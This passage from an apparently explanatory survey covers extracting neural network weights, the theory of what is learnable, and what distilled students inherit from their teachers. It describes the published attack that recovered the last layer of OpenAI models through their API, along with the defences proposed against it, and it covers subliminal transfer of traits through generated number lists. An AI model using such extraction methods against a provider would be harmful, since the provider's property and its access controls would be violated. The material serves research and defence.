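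- It compared candidate neurons with the true ones to set their scale and, for leaky ReLU, to decide which to accept.
- It used the true weights and biases to work out the signs.

The first kind of access made a large difference. In another set of runs on the ReLU cluster network, the program recovered 142 neurons with it and 24 without it. The higher counts for leaky ReLU also come partly from the looser rule for accepting candidates.

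In 24 runs on the cluster networks, the researchers then replaced the last kind of access with weights taken from the copy. The step that works out the signs was right in 836 of 1,810 cases (46.19%), compared with about 69% when it used the true weights. The finished copies still agreed with their targets on an average of 99.658% of test inputs, so someone who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the sign step had been wrong more than half the time.

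### One layer of a commercial language model

Outsiders have recovered much less of the structure of language models, but what they have recovered came from models in commercial use. The recovery depends on the size of the last layer and does not involve bends.

The number of activations that feed a language model's last layer is its hidden dimension. It is typically a few thousand, while the layer may produce 50,000 or more logits. The logits therefore can't vary independently. Suppose a tiny model has two final activations, h₁ and h₂, and four possible fragments with these logits:

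h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂

For every prompt, the third logit is the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. An outsider who compares the logits for several prompts can see that only two of the four vary independently, so the hidden dimension is 2. The outsider can also use these relations to recover the last layer's weights, but only up to a mixing of the activations, because the weights can be adjusted to compensate and give the same logits. This ambiguity is much larger than rescaling, since it leaves the meaning of each activation undetermined.

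Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI's service didn't return all the logits, but it showed the probabilities of the top few fragments and let customers raise any fragment's score, which was enough to work out the rest. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they agreed not to publish, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated the same model's hidden dimension at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

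The last layer is a small share of a large model. GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI has published, has 175 billion weights, a hidden dimension of 12,288 and a vocabulary of 50,257 text fragments. Its last layer therefore has about 618 million weights, or 0.35% of the total. The attack doesn't reach the other 99.65%, which turns the prompt into the final activations.

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after the researchers told them about the attack. The paper's proposed defences include adding noise to the outputs and stopping customers from adjusting scores and seeing probabilities in the same request. Such changes mostly make the attack more expensive rather than impossible, because the paper also describes slower versions that use only the chosen fragment, as long as customers can still adjust the scores.

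Later work has recovered information about slightly earlier parts of the model. Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) that a language model's outputs also lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, whose shape depends on the weights of the model's last steps. They recovered the ellipse for small models but judged that doing so would be infeasible for models of commercial size.

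### What limits the methods

The complete attacks on ReLU networks differ enormously in how many queries they need. The table gives the number of queries divided by the number of weights and biases in each network.

| Attack | What the outsider sees | Inner layers | Weights and biases | Queries for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | raw output | 40 and 20 neurons | 4,081 | about 170 |
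| Shen and colleagues, architecture unknown | raw output | 64 and 64 | 55,050 | about 150 |
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* | label | four of 16 | 13,546 | about 390,000 |
| The same attack | label | six of 16 | 14,090 | about 7.5 million |

Recovering each weight takes thousands of times more queries when only labels are visible, although the networks also differ in depth. In the last two rows, the kind of access is the same, but adding two layers makes the network only 4% larger and multiplies the queries by about 20. The researchers chose to collect 20 times as many corners for the deeper networks, so this increase doesn't measure the minimum number of queries needed. They collected more because later layers offer fewer informative corners and errors in the weights already recovered carry over into the next layer.

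All these attacks also rely on the model calculating with high precision. In the one-neuron example, the outputs at x = 2.999 and x = 3 are 6.994 and 7. A common 16-bit format for large models, bfloat16, can't represent any number between 6.96875 and 7, so both outputs would be rounded to 7 and the slope would seem to be zero. The outsider could use inputs that are further apart, but in a network with thousands of neurons, other bends would lie between them. Ito and colleagues regard reliable extraction under realistic numerical noise as an open problem.

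The largest network in these experiments, the photograph classifier with 832 inner neurons, has fewer than a million weights and biases. Large language models have hundreds of thousands of times as many weights. Chen and colleagues also attacked a network with the same design as the classifier. They recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second, apart from their signs, but they used the target's gradients to find the corners.

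Researchers have extended the attacks to convolutional networks and several other neuron types, but the theory of bends applies only when the output is made of straight pieces and the outsider can send any input. Most current language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their outputs have no bends to find. Their users can send only whole fragments of text, so they cannot move an input gradually towards the point where a neuron switches.

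## What learning a model costs a learner with limited computation

The extraction attacks on ReLU networks are particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might succeed where one of them fails. Learning theorists study the more general question of whether any algorithm could learn the model from a reasonable amount of data in a reasonable time.

The standard definition of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out. The learner knows only that an unknown function f belongs to some class, such as all the functions that one architecture can compute. It receives random inputs x, each with the answer f(x), and returns a prediction rule h. An algorithm PAC-learns the class if, with probability at least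 1 − δ,

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

This must hold for every f in the class, every distribution of inputs, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. Learning is efficient if the number of examples and the running time grow at most polynomially in the input size n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

If f is a teacher, h is a student that agrees with it on at least a 1 − ε share of inputs. The student can take any form that is quick to evaluate, so PAC learning concerns output learnability. Proofs that a class is hard to learn still matter for structure, because a learner that recovered the teacher's weights could use the recovered network as h. If no efficient learner can predict the teacher's outputs, then none can recover its structure from the same examples.

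The definition applies only to classes of functions. Any single function has a trivial learner, which is a program that prints that function without looking at the data. A proof that a class is hard shows that every efficient algorithm fails on some member of the class, but it can't show which of two trained models is easier to learn.

### Expressing a function, determining it and finding it

For a network to learn a function, some setting of its weights must compute the function, the examples must rule out the alternatives, and the learner must find the right setting in reasonable time.

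The answers can differ, as they do for parity, the main example in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a teacher takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and reports whether the number of "yes" inputs in a secret subset is odd or even. A network of modest size can compute any such function. There are 2^100 possible subsets, but each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 110 examples almost certainly leave only the right one.

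Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can't efficiently find the secret subset that defines a parity. It adjusts the weights using averages over many examples, and two different parities give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. The averages are therefore almost the same for any secret subset. The computer scientist Michael Kearns proved that no efficient learner can learn parities from such averages alone if each average may contain a small error.

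Other learners can find the subset easily, because each example is a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a computer can solve 110 of them almost instantly. An outsider who chooses the inputs can find the subset in 100 queries by setting one input at a time to "yes". If some of the answers are wrong at random, however, the equations contradict one another. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, note that most researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn parity from random examples with such errors.

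Sandbrink and colleagues' students mostly failed because they settled in wrong minima, but parity can be hard to learn even when there are no wrong minima. Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs step by step up a tree and can compute parity. They prove that every local minimum is a perfect solution, as long as the weights are no larger than they need to be. But near a half-learned parity of n inputs, the loss is so flat that moving the weights a small distance r lowers it by at most an amount on the order of r^(n/2). With 40 inputs and r = 0.1, this is about 10⁻²⁰.

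### Networks with random weights

Networks with random weights, which are less artificial than parity, can also be hard to learn. In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019) proved that learnability falls exponentially with depth when the teacher's weights are random and normally distributed. Each neuron in these teachers outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of its weighted sum.

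The proof follows two inputs through the network. Let c be their similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they match on half their entries. On average, one random layer changes it to

(2/π) · arcsin(c)

Two inputs that match on 95% of their entries start with a similarity of 0.9. In a very wide network, this similarity falls to about 0.71 after one layer, 0.14 after five and 0.015 after ten. Knowing the network's final output for one input then hardly helps to predict its output for the other.

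Das and colleagues show that when learners rely on averages, as gradient descent does, any advantage they have over guessing shrinks exponentially with depth unless the number of queries grows exponentially. A simple linear model already achieves an advantage that shrinks at this kind of rate, so the theorem is close to the best possible.

They also trained students on 10 million examples from teachers with 2 to 20 layers. The students, which knew the architecture but not the weights, predicted shallow teachers almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the deepest ones. Making the students wider or deeper made no significant difference. With sigmoid neurons, which have a smooth S-shaped response, the score was still 0.95 at 11 layers (guessing scores 0.5), then dropped abruptly to chance. In the 2018 experiments on output learnability, untrained deep networks were also hard to copy.

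Even shallow networks can be hard to learn. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and random weights drawn from a normal, uniform or similar distribution. They prove that no efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks on every distribution of inputs. So a property that nearly all these networks share cannot be enough to make a network easy to learn.

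This theorem depends on an unproved assumption about logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions on yes-or-no variables, and a condition holds if at least one of its K variables has the required value. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell solvable puzzles from random ones, even when the random ones have so many conditions that they almost certainly have no solution.

The theorem also imposes a severe condition by allowing an adversary to choose the distribution of inputs after seeing the weights. Das and colleagues cite several algorithms that provably learn two-layer networks when the inputs are normally distributed and some further assumptions hold.

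### Why these results don't describe trained models

Training changes the weights, so a theorem about random weights may not apply to a trained network. The random layers that Das and colleagues study push similar inputs apart, whereas a photo classifier has to give similar answers to different pictures of a cat. Their proof also covers only sign neurons, and they left the ReLU case as a conjecture. Daniely and Vardi report that later work extended the result to ReLU and other activation functions.

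The inputs in hardness proofs can be just as unusual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes a proof in which the difficult examples are encryptions of random messages. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every function of a certain kind on every distribution, but it doesn't show that learning is hard on ordinary data such as photographs.

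Cryptographic assumptions can also be stronger than necessary. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that they make typical members of a class hard to learn, although a hardness result needs only one hard member. The paper proves hardness from the weaker assumption that certain standard problems have no efficient solution in the worst case, but only by also limiting the number of examples.

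More access can make a model easier to learn. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), learning some step-by-step reasoning models from only questions and final answers is as hard as breaking a cipher. These models become easy to learn when the learner also sees the intermediate steps, as long as all the steps come from a single source.

Golowich and colleagues give the most direct positive result for language models. It concerns a table of a model's logits, with a row for every prompt and a column for every possible continuation. The table has rank at most d if every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. If the table is close enough to low rank, a learner who can ask for the logits after any text can efficiently build a close imitation of the model. Samples of the model's text alone may not be enough, because even a model whose table has rank 2 can encode noisy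 parity.

Real models meet this condition only loosely. The theorem requires the error of the rank-d approximation to shrink as a high power of 1/d. In a test on OLMo2-1b, an open language model with about a billion weights, the error shrank roughly as 1/d^0.1, so halving it would take a rank about 1,000 times higher. Still, a simplified version of the algorithm learned from a very small model to write readable, if odd, children's stories. Even in the ideal case, the learner learns the teacher's probabilities but not its weights.

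### A short program that no efficient learner can predict

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a secret seed of, say, 128 random bits into a much longer string. It is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from truly random bits by more than a negligible margin. Equivalently, no efficient learner can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

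A related construction, the pseudorandom function, uses a secret key to give an unpredictable yes-or-no answer to each input. About 140 answers almost certainly rule out all but one of the 2^128 possible keys. But Servedio explains that no efficient learner can predict further answers, even if it chooses which inputs to query. A network that computes such a function would be small, perfectly accurate at its task and almost impossible to learn from outside, though anyone who had its weights could predict every answer by running it.

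Ordinary measures of information don't account for this difficulty. A million bits from a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed contain only 128 bits of Shannon information, because the seed determines all of them, but they look like a million random bits to an observer with limited computing time.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. Let X be the data, and let P be a program that assigns probabilities to possible data within a time limit T. Choose the program P* that minimises

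|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term for P* is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity counts the structure that an observer with that time limit can use, and the entropy counts what still looks random. For a secure generator, the entropy is almost the full length of the output and the epiplexity is close to a small constant, because the best description available is "all strings are equally likely".

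### Three rules of the same size

Cellular automata show how differently such short programs can behave. Each automaton here is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and at every step a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language-model-style networks to predict the last row from the first.

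| Rule | A cell's new value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | low | low |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | maximal | none |
| 54 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the cell is 1; at least one neighbour is 1 | medium | high |

Under rule 15, the last row is the first row shifted sideways, and the networks learned this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computation, because the rule produces moving patterns that collide in partly predictable ways.

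Rules 15 and 30 both have low epiplexity, though Rule 15 is very easy to predict and Rule 30 is practically impossible to predict. Epiplexity alone therefore does not measure how hard data are to predict. A low value means that the observer finds little structure to learn, and the entropy is needed to tell whether the data are simple or look random.

The epiplexity of the same data also depends on the observer's computing power. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the last row directly, while others worked through the intermediate rows. With little computation, direct prediction did better, and its epiplexity rose as the networks learned more about the patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity fell sharply. They had probably found the one-line rule, which takes few bits to describe but many steps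 to run.

### Counting the bits a student receives

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from trained networks. This requires estimating the length of a network's shortest description. Listing the weights gives a poor estimate, because the list is equally long whether the network has learned a lot or almost nothing.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, published in July, describe a network by the training that produced it. Their method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a student's probabilities P are from a teacher's probabilities Q:

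KL(Q‖P) = sum over all outcomes x of Q(x) · log₂(Q(x)/P(x))

The divergence is zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 75% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is about 0.19 bits.

Imagine a sender who wants a receiver to end up with an exact copy of a trained student. Both begin with the same untrained student P₀, the same training procedure and the same seed for generating random numbers. At each step t:

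1. The current student, P_t, generates a numbered list of candidate batches of training data. The receiver can generate the same list.
2. The sender uses a teacher, Q_t, to pick one candidate, by a rule which ensures that the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities.
3. The sender transmits the number of the chosen candidate.
4. Sender and receiver both train their copies of the student on that batch, which produces P_{t+1}.

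The receiver never needs the teacher. If teacher and student already agree, the first candidate will do and the message is very short. The more they differ, the further down the list the sender has to look. The expected total length of the messages over T steps is at most

L = sum from t = 0 to T − 1 of [KL(Q_t‖P_t) + 2·log₂(1 + KL(Q_t‖P_t)) + 5.21]

For the large batches used in practice, the last two terms are negligible, and the student's description length is close to the summed KL divergence. Sending a model this way would take far too long, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the divergence. Calculating the length doesn't require this search. It can be done by sampling directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

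The teacher usually has the same architecture and starting weights as the student and learns from real data, staying slightly ahead of the student. The length of the code depends on the path the teacher takes during training. Qiu and colleagues periodically reset the teacher to the student's current state and trained it on real data until it regained its earlier performance. The resulting teacher was just as good but closer to the student, and the code was shorter.

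### Code length, size and performance

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on networks that predict text or image pixels, and measured performance by loss, which is lower when a network gives the correct next item a higher probability. The codes for networks with 100 million weights used fewer than 4 bits per weight. An uncompressed copy uses 32, and 4 is a common target for compressing language models.

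Larger networks needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Groups of up to eight networks that averaged their predictions also needed fewer bits than a single network with the same loss. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the saving with larger networks to the extra computation they use in encoding and decoding.

When training data grew in proportion to network size, the code came to around one bit per weight. Larger networks had longer codes in total but used fewer bits per weight. Within a single run, the code can only get longer, even as the loss falls. A long code can therefore go with good performance in one comparison and poor efficiency in another.

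An analysis from October 2026 links description length to a different aspect of performance. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, study the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new examples than on those it trained on. They divide the training set into 40 blocks. A network trained on the earlier blocks predicts the labels in the next one, and L_preq is the total number of bits needed to encode the labels using these predictions. L̂ is the number of bits needed with the finished network, which has already seen all the labels. The difference, called the regret, is

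R = L_preq − L̂

Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, the regret is at least as large as a description length of the trained weights, given the inputs and the training procedure. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, those with longer descriptions tended to have larger generalisation gaps. The correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.25 or less for an older estimate of the information in the weights.

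Some of this correlation is expected. The network predicts each block before training on it, so L_preq already measures its performance on unseen examples at each stage of training.

The theorem also requires the finished network to fit its training labels well without memorising them so completely that its weights reveal them. Nobody can check this condition directly. Of 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, three that had barely learned their training data had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length. Yang and colleagues did not test transformers.

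A network can have a small generalisation gap and still be inaccurate. For example, one that is right 40% of the time on both its training photographs and new ones has no gap.

### Bits received and mechanisms learned

The summed KL divergence quantifies what passes from teacher to student, but it doesn't measure structural learnability because it depends on the teacher only through its probabilities. Two sequences of teachers with identical outputs give the same total for the same student, even if the neurons in one are reversed relative to the other, as in Ramakrishnan's example. Qiu and colleagues also note that the code describes the student exactly, but not the teacher.

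The total divergence can be large even when the student has learned nothing useful. Suppose the teacher has the key to a pseudorandom function with one-bit answers and the student can only guess. The teacher gives each correct answer a probability of 100% and the student gives it 50%, so the divergence is one bit per question. After a million new questions the total is a million bits, although the key is only 128 bits long and the student still can't predict the next answer. Epiplexity doesn't have this problem, because the program that fits its definition would be a short one that guesses. The teachers Qiu and colleagues usually use avoid it too, since they learn from data with the same architecture as the student and couldn't find the key either.

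The total also includes bits that the student later forgets. If a student learned one mechanism and then replaced it with another, the total would include the bits for both.

Even an accurate measure of how much a student model retained would not identify the mechanism. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes an experiment in which some networks were trained on chess games with the moves followed by the final position, and others with the final position first. The second order had higher epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of network solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the position first were better at judging which side was ahead. The researchers attribute this to a richer internal picture of the board. The epiplexity figures show that these networks had learned more, but only a separate test suggested what the extra structure was for, and that test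 didn't examine the networks' circuits.

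## What distilled students inherit from a teacher's internals

We can't tell which mechanisms a student ends up with from the number of bits that pass to it from its teacher. Experiments with language models show that a student can match its teacher's answers without matching its internals, and can learn things those answers don't visibly contain. Finding out what the student inherited can therefore require looking inside it.

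### How a student's circuits differ from its teacher's

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with its student DistilGPT2. GPT-2 has 12 layers and 124 million weights, while DistilGPT2 has 6 layers and 82 million weights. Both models had to continue a rising sequence of numbers scattered through filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The score was the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the text.

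The researchers studied attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. To disable a component, they replaced its activations with average values from scrambled prompts. They counted a component as part of the circuit if disabling it lowered the score by at least 20%. When they disabled everything outside the circuit, each model kept about 80% of its score. When they disabled only the circuit, each model gave the wrong number a higher probability than the right one.

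The table shows how much of its score each model lost when the researchers disabled the head that does a particular job.

| Job of the attention head | Loss in GPT-2 | Loss in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks out the numbers in the text | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Helps to work out the next number | 35% | 78% |
| Detects repeated items | 28% | no such head found |

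The student, DistilGPT2, kept three of the four heads but depended on each of them much more. Further tests suggest that the missing head mainly records the previous number. The student also merged two steps. GPT-2 works out the next number using MLP blocks in two neighbouring layers, while DistilGPT2 uses one block whose activations resemble both. DistilGPT2 has no close counterpart to another GPT-2 block, which pushes the model towards repeating the last number, a mistake in this task.

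Haskins and Adams found that students also relied more heavily on single components than their teachers did in two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama-3.1-8B with the 4-billion-weight Minitron. Part of this increase is expected. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so the average loss from disabling one component would double even if the losses added up to the same total. The average rose by more than that, about fourfold in the GPT-2 pair and about 2.6 or 2.7 times in the other two.

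GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 are a weak test of whether matching answers imply matching internals, because their answers don't match closely. GPT-2 scored 6.11 on the number task and DistilGPT2 scored 3.75. The Llama pair is a better test, since the student scored slightly higher than its teacher. But disabling any one of eight components lowered the student's score by at least a fifth, while only two components in the teacher had that large an effect. None of the comparisons includes a model of the student's size trained without a teacher, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from distillation and how much from having fewer layers.

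To compare models without tracing whole circuits by hand, Haskins and Adams match each teacher component to the most similar one in the student and average

S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

over the pairs. S is the similarity of the two components' activations, and I_T and I_S are their importance to the task in teacher and student, scaled so that each model's most important component has a value of 1. The GPT-2 pair averaged 0.95 and the BERT pair 0.89, although the BERT models' scores on the task were closer together. The BERT models were both poor at the task, however, which kept the gap between their scores small. The scale is also generous, since GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, still averaged 0.77.

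Llama and its student Minitron averaged 0.98, the highest of any pair on this task. Minitron is Llama with half its layers removed and the rest trained on Llama's outputs, so it began with many of its teacher's weights. Starting with those weights may explain the close match better than the training does.

### Students that train on activations

A student can copy its teacher's internals more closely if it has access to them. In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) trained a single neuron to reproduce an image classifier with 4,096 ReLU neurons. The neuron runs many times on each image. At each step, it computes a weighted sum of the image and its own earlier outputs, then adds the result to its input for the next step.

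The single neuron uses the same weights at every step, and the weight it gives to an earlier output depends only on how many steps ago that output appeared. Suppose it reproduces three of the teacher's neurons at steps 1, 2 and 3. The connections from the first to the second and from the second to the third both span one step, so they would have to share a weight. At steps 1, 2 and 4, the three possible connections span 1, 2 and 3 steps, so each can have its own weight. Magen and colleagues prove that any network has a schedule without such clashes, whose length grows as the square of the number of neurons. The neuron outputs zero at the unused steps.

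The teacher classified 72.15% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Five students trained on all its activations and logits for 4,000 photographs. On the test photographs, they averaged 72.106% accuracy and 99.484% agreement with the teacher.

The "single neuron" student had about 244,000 adjustable numbers. It differed in form from the teacher, but the researchers gave it the teacher's architecture, including which neurons connect and which connections share a weight, and withheld only the values of the weights. The teacher's activations then split one hard problem into thousands of easy ones, because they provided the inputs and output of every neuron the student had to imitate.

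By contrast, agreement stayed below 80% in Stanton and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, where the students saw only outputs. The tasks and networks differ, so the comparison is rough, and Magen and colleagues did not train a student on answers alone. They do prove that when such a neuron outputs only 0 or 1, an efficient learner can learn it from complete records of its steps but, if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, not from final answers alone. Seeing the steps also matters for the step-by-step reasoning models described earlier.

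### Matching chosen parts of the teacher

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, trained students to match only the parts of a teacher that matter for one task. The teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the students had 1 or 3 billion. In the main task, a model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. Earlier research had already identified the attention heads involved. The method has three steps:

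1. Disable each relevant head in the student and in the teacher, and record how far accuracy falls.
2. Pair each student head with the teacher head whose removal has the most similar effect.
3. Train the paired student heads to give the teacher's answers and to produce activations like those of their partners.

The training loss is

loss on the teacher's answers + λ × sum over pairs of (1 − CKA)

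where λ sets the weight of the second goal. CKA (centred kernel alignment) is 1 when the examples that produce similar activations in one head also do so in the other, and 0 when there is no such relationship.

The larger student's accuracy was 72% before training, 77% after its circuit heads trained on answers alone, and 82% after circuit distillation, compared with 85% for the teacher. Accuracy fell to 63% when the researchers paired heads at random, and reached 79% when they matched whole layers instead of heads. On a second task, about what characters in a story believe, circuit distillation raised the same student's accuracy from 58% to 65%. The teacher scored 76%.

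Better accuracy doesn't prove that the mechanism moved, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the smaller student directly, using new prompts from the box task.

| Measure | Before training | Answers only | Circuit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Share of attention on the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of paired heads' importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

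The rise in CKA is weak evidence because the training rewarded it. The other two measures, which were not training goals, suggest that the student's heads took on more of their partners' roles, although a correlation of 0.55 leaves large differences. The method of pairing heads may explain some of these differences, since two heads can matter equally to a task but do different jobs.

Training the students to match the activations of the teacher's heads, without its answers, barely improved accuracy on the box task, which rose from 72% to 73% in the larger student and stayed at 68% in the smaller one. The method also needs open weights, a known circuit and a student that can already do the task to some extent.

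### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

If students usually pick up less of the teacher's internals than their answers suggest, they can also pick up more than anyone can see in the teacher's answers. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

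1. Give a language model a system prompt, which is a standing instruction, to love a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained.)
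4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal.

After training on numbers the teacher generated, the copy names the teacher's favorite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open models. The effect also appears when the training data is code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) review the original controls in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. Other language models that inspected the lists could not identify the animal. A copy of the teacher's model also failed when it read many of the lists in its prompt instead of training on them. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that a student built on a different base model didn't acquire the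 trait either.

The lists must contain some trace of the instruction, because otherwise training on them could not have an effect specific to it. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses, but only a student that closely resembles the teacher develops a preference for an animal from training on those numbers.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

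s = η·JᵀJd

and the overlap between the two changes is

s · d = η·‖Jd‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. If d was a training step that made the teacher better at some task, the student's step also makes the student better at that task, whatever inputs it trains on. The exception is when d doesn't change the outputs the student is trained on.

A model with one adjustable weight w and two outputs, A = wx and B = 3wx, shows why the starting point matters. Teacher and student both start at w = 1. Training on A moves the teacher to w = 2, so its B becomes 6x. Training the student only to match the teacher's B also moves it to w = 2, so its A matches too. If the student's second output were instead B = −3wx, matching 6x would require w = −2. Its A would then be −2x, which is further from the teacher's 2x than the x it started with.

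Cloud and colleagues showed the same thing with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Besides its ten digit outputs, the network has extra outputs that correspond to no digit. A student trained to match only the teacher's extra outputs can learn to recognise digits if it starts with the same initial weights as the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) traces this to the layers that both sets of outputs share. Matching the extra outputs changes those layers in a direction that also improves the digit outputs.

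The theorem covers only a single small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that as a teacher moves further from the shared start, it gets better at its task and easier to tell apart from the untrained model, but a student may recover a smaller fraction of what the teacher learned. Kitkana and Arora's *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studied many steps of training in the digit experiment. Throughout training, the direction that matched the extra outputs overlapped weakly with the direction that taught the task, and this overlap helped cause the transfer. A proposed defence reduced the overlap but didn't stop the student from learning.

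### Competing explanations for language models

The theorem doesn't directly cover the main language model experiment, because instructing the teacher to love owls doesn't change its weights. Researchers proposed several explanations for that case in 2026.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its activations. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with the animal instruction and with a neutral one. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, nearly all the transfer disappeared. When they added the vector to a model without the instruction, that model's lists passed on the trait.

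The student's activations also shifted in a similar direction during training. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to pick up a preference for those whose vector changed the original model's stated preference. For four animals, including rabbits and giraffes, the vector had no effect on the original model and students did not pick up the preference.

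Hadley and Gultepe asked what links an animal to particular numbers. The link could come from meaning, as it would if a cat lover wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or it could be an accident of the model's weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken links of meaning, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This shows that accidental links can transmit a trait, but they tried only one version of the test, and it doesn't show that such links account for all of the transfer in an ordinary model.

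These two results are compatible, because an accidental link could still carry a steering vector. But Hadley and Gultepe also report that students learned a steering vector only when the teacher had been given one, and not when it had an instruction, which conflicts with Blank and colleagues' account. The two groups may disagree partly because they looked for different vectors. Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the teacher's actual instruction, while Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from questions about 55 animals, so their comparison could have missed a direction that a student learned. That doesn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to pass on the trait by training a single vector on the lists, though they tried this at only one layer of each model. The two groups also ran their central tests on different models.

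Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to the method of fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to them, which is more restricted at lower ranks. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

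The effect also depended on the wording around the question. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when the researchers removed the system prompt from training, which began by telling the model it was Qwen. For students with other animals, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect, and applying it everywhere else produced very little.

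Results also vary between research groups. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but some of Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 student models named the teacher's preferred animal almost every time.

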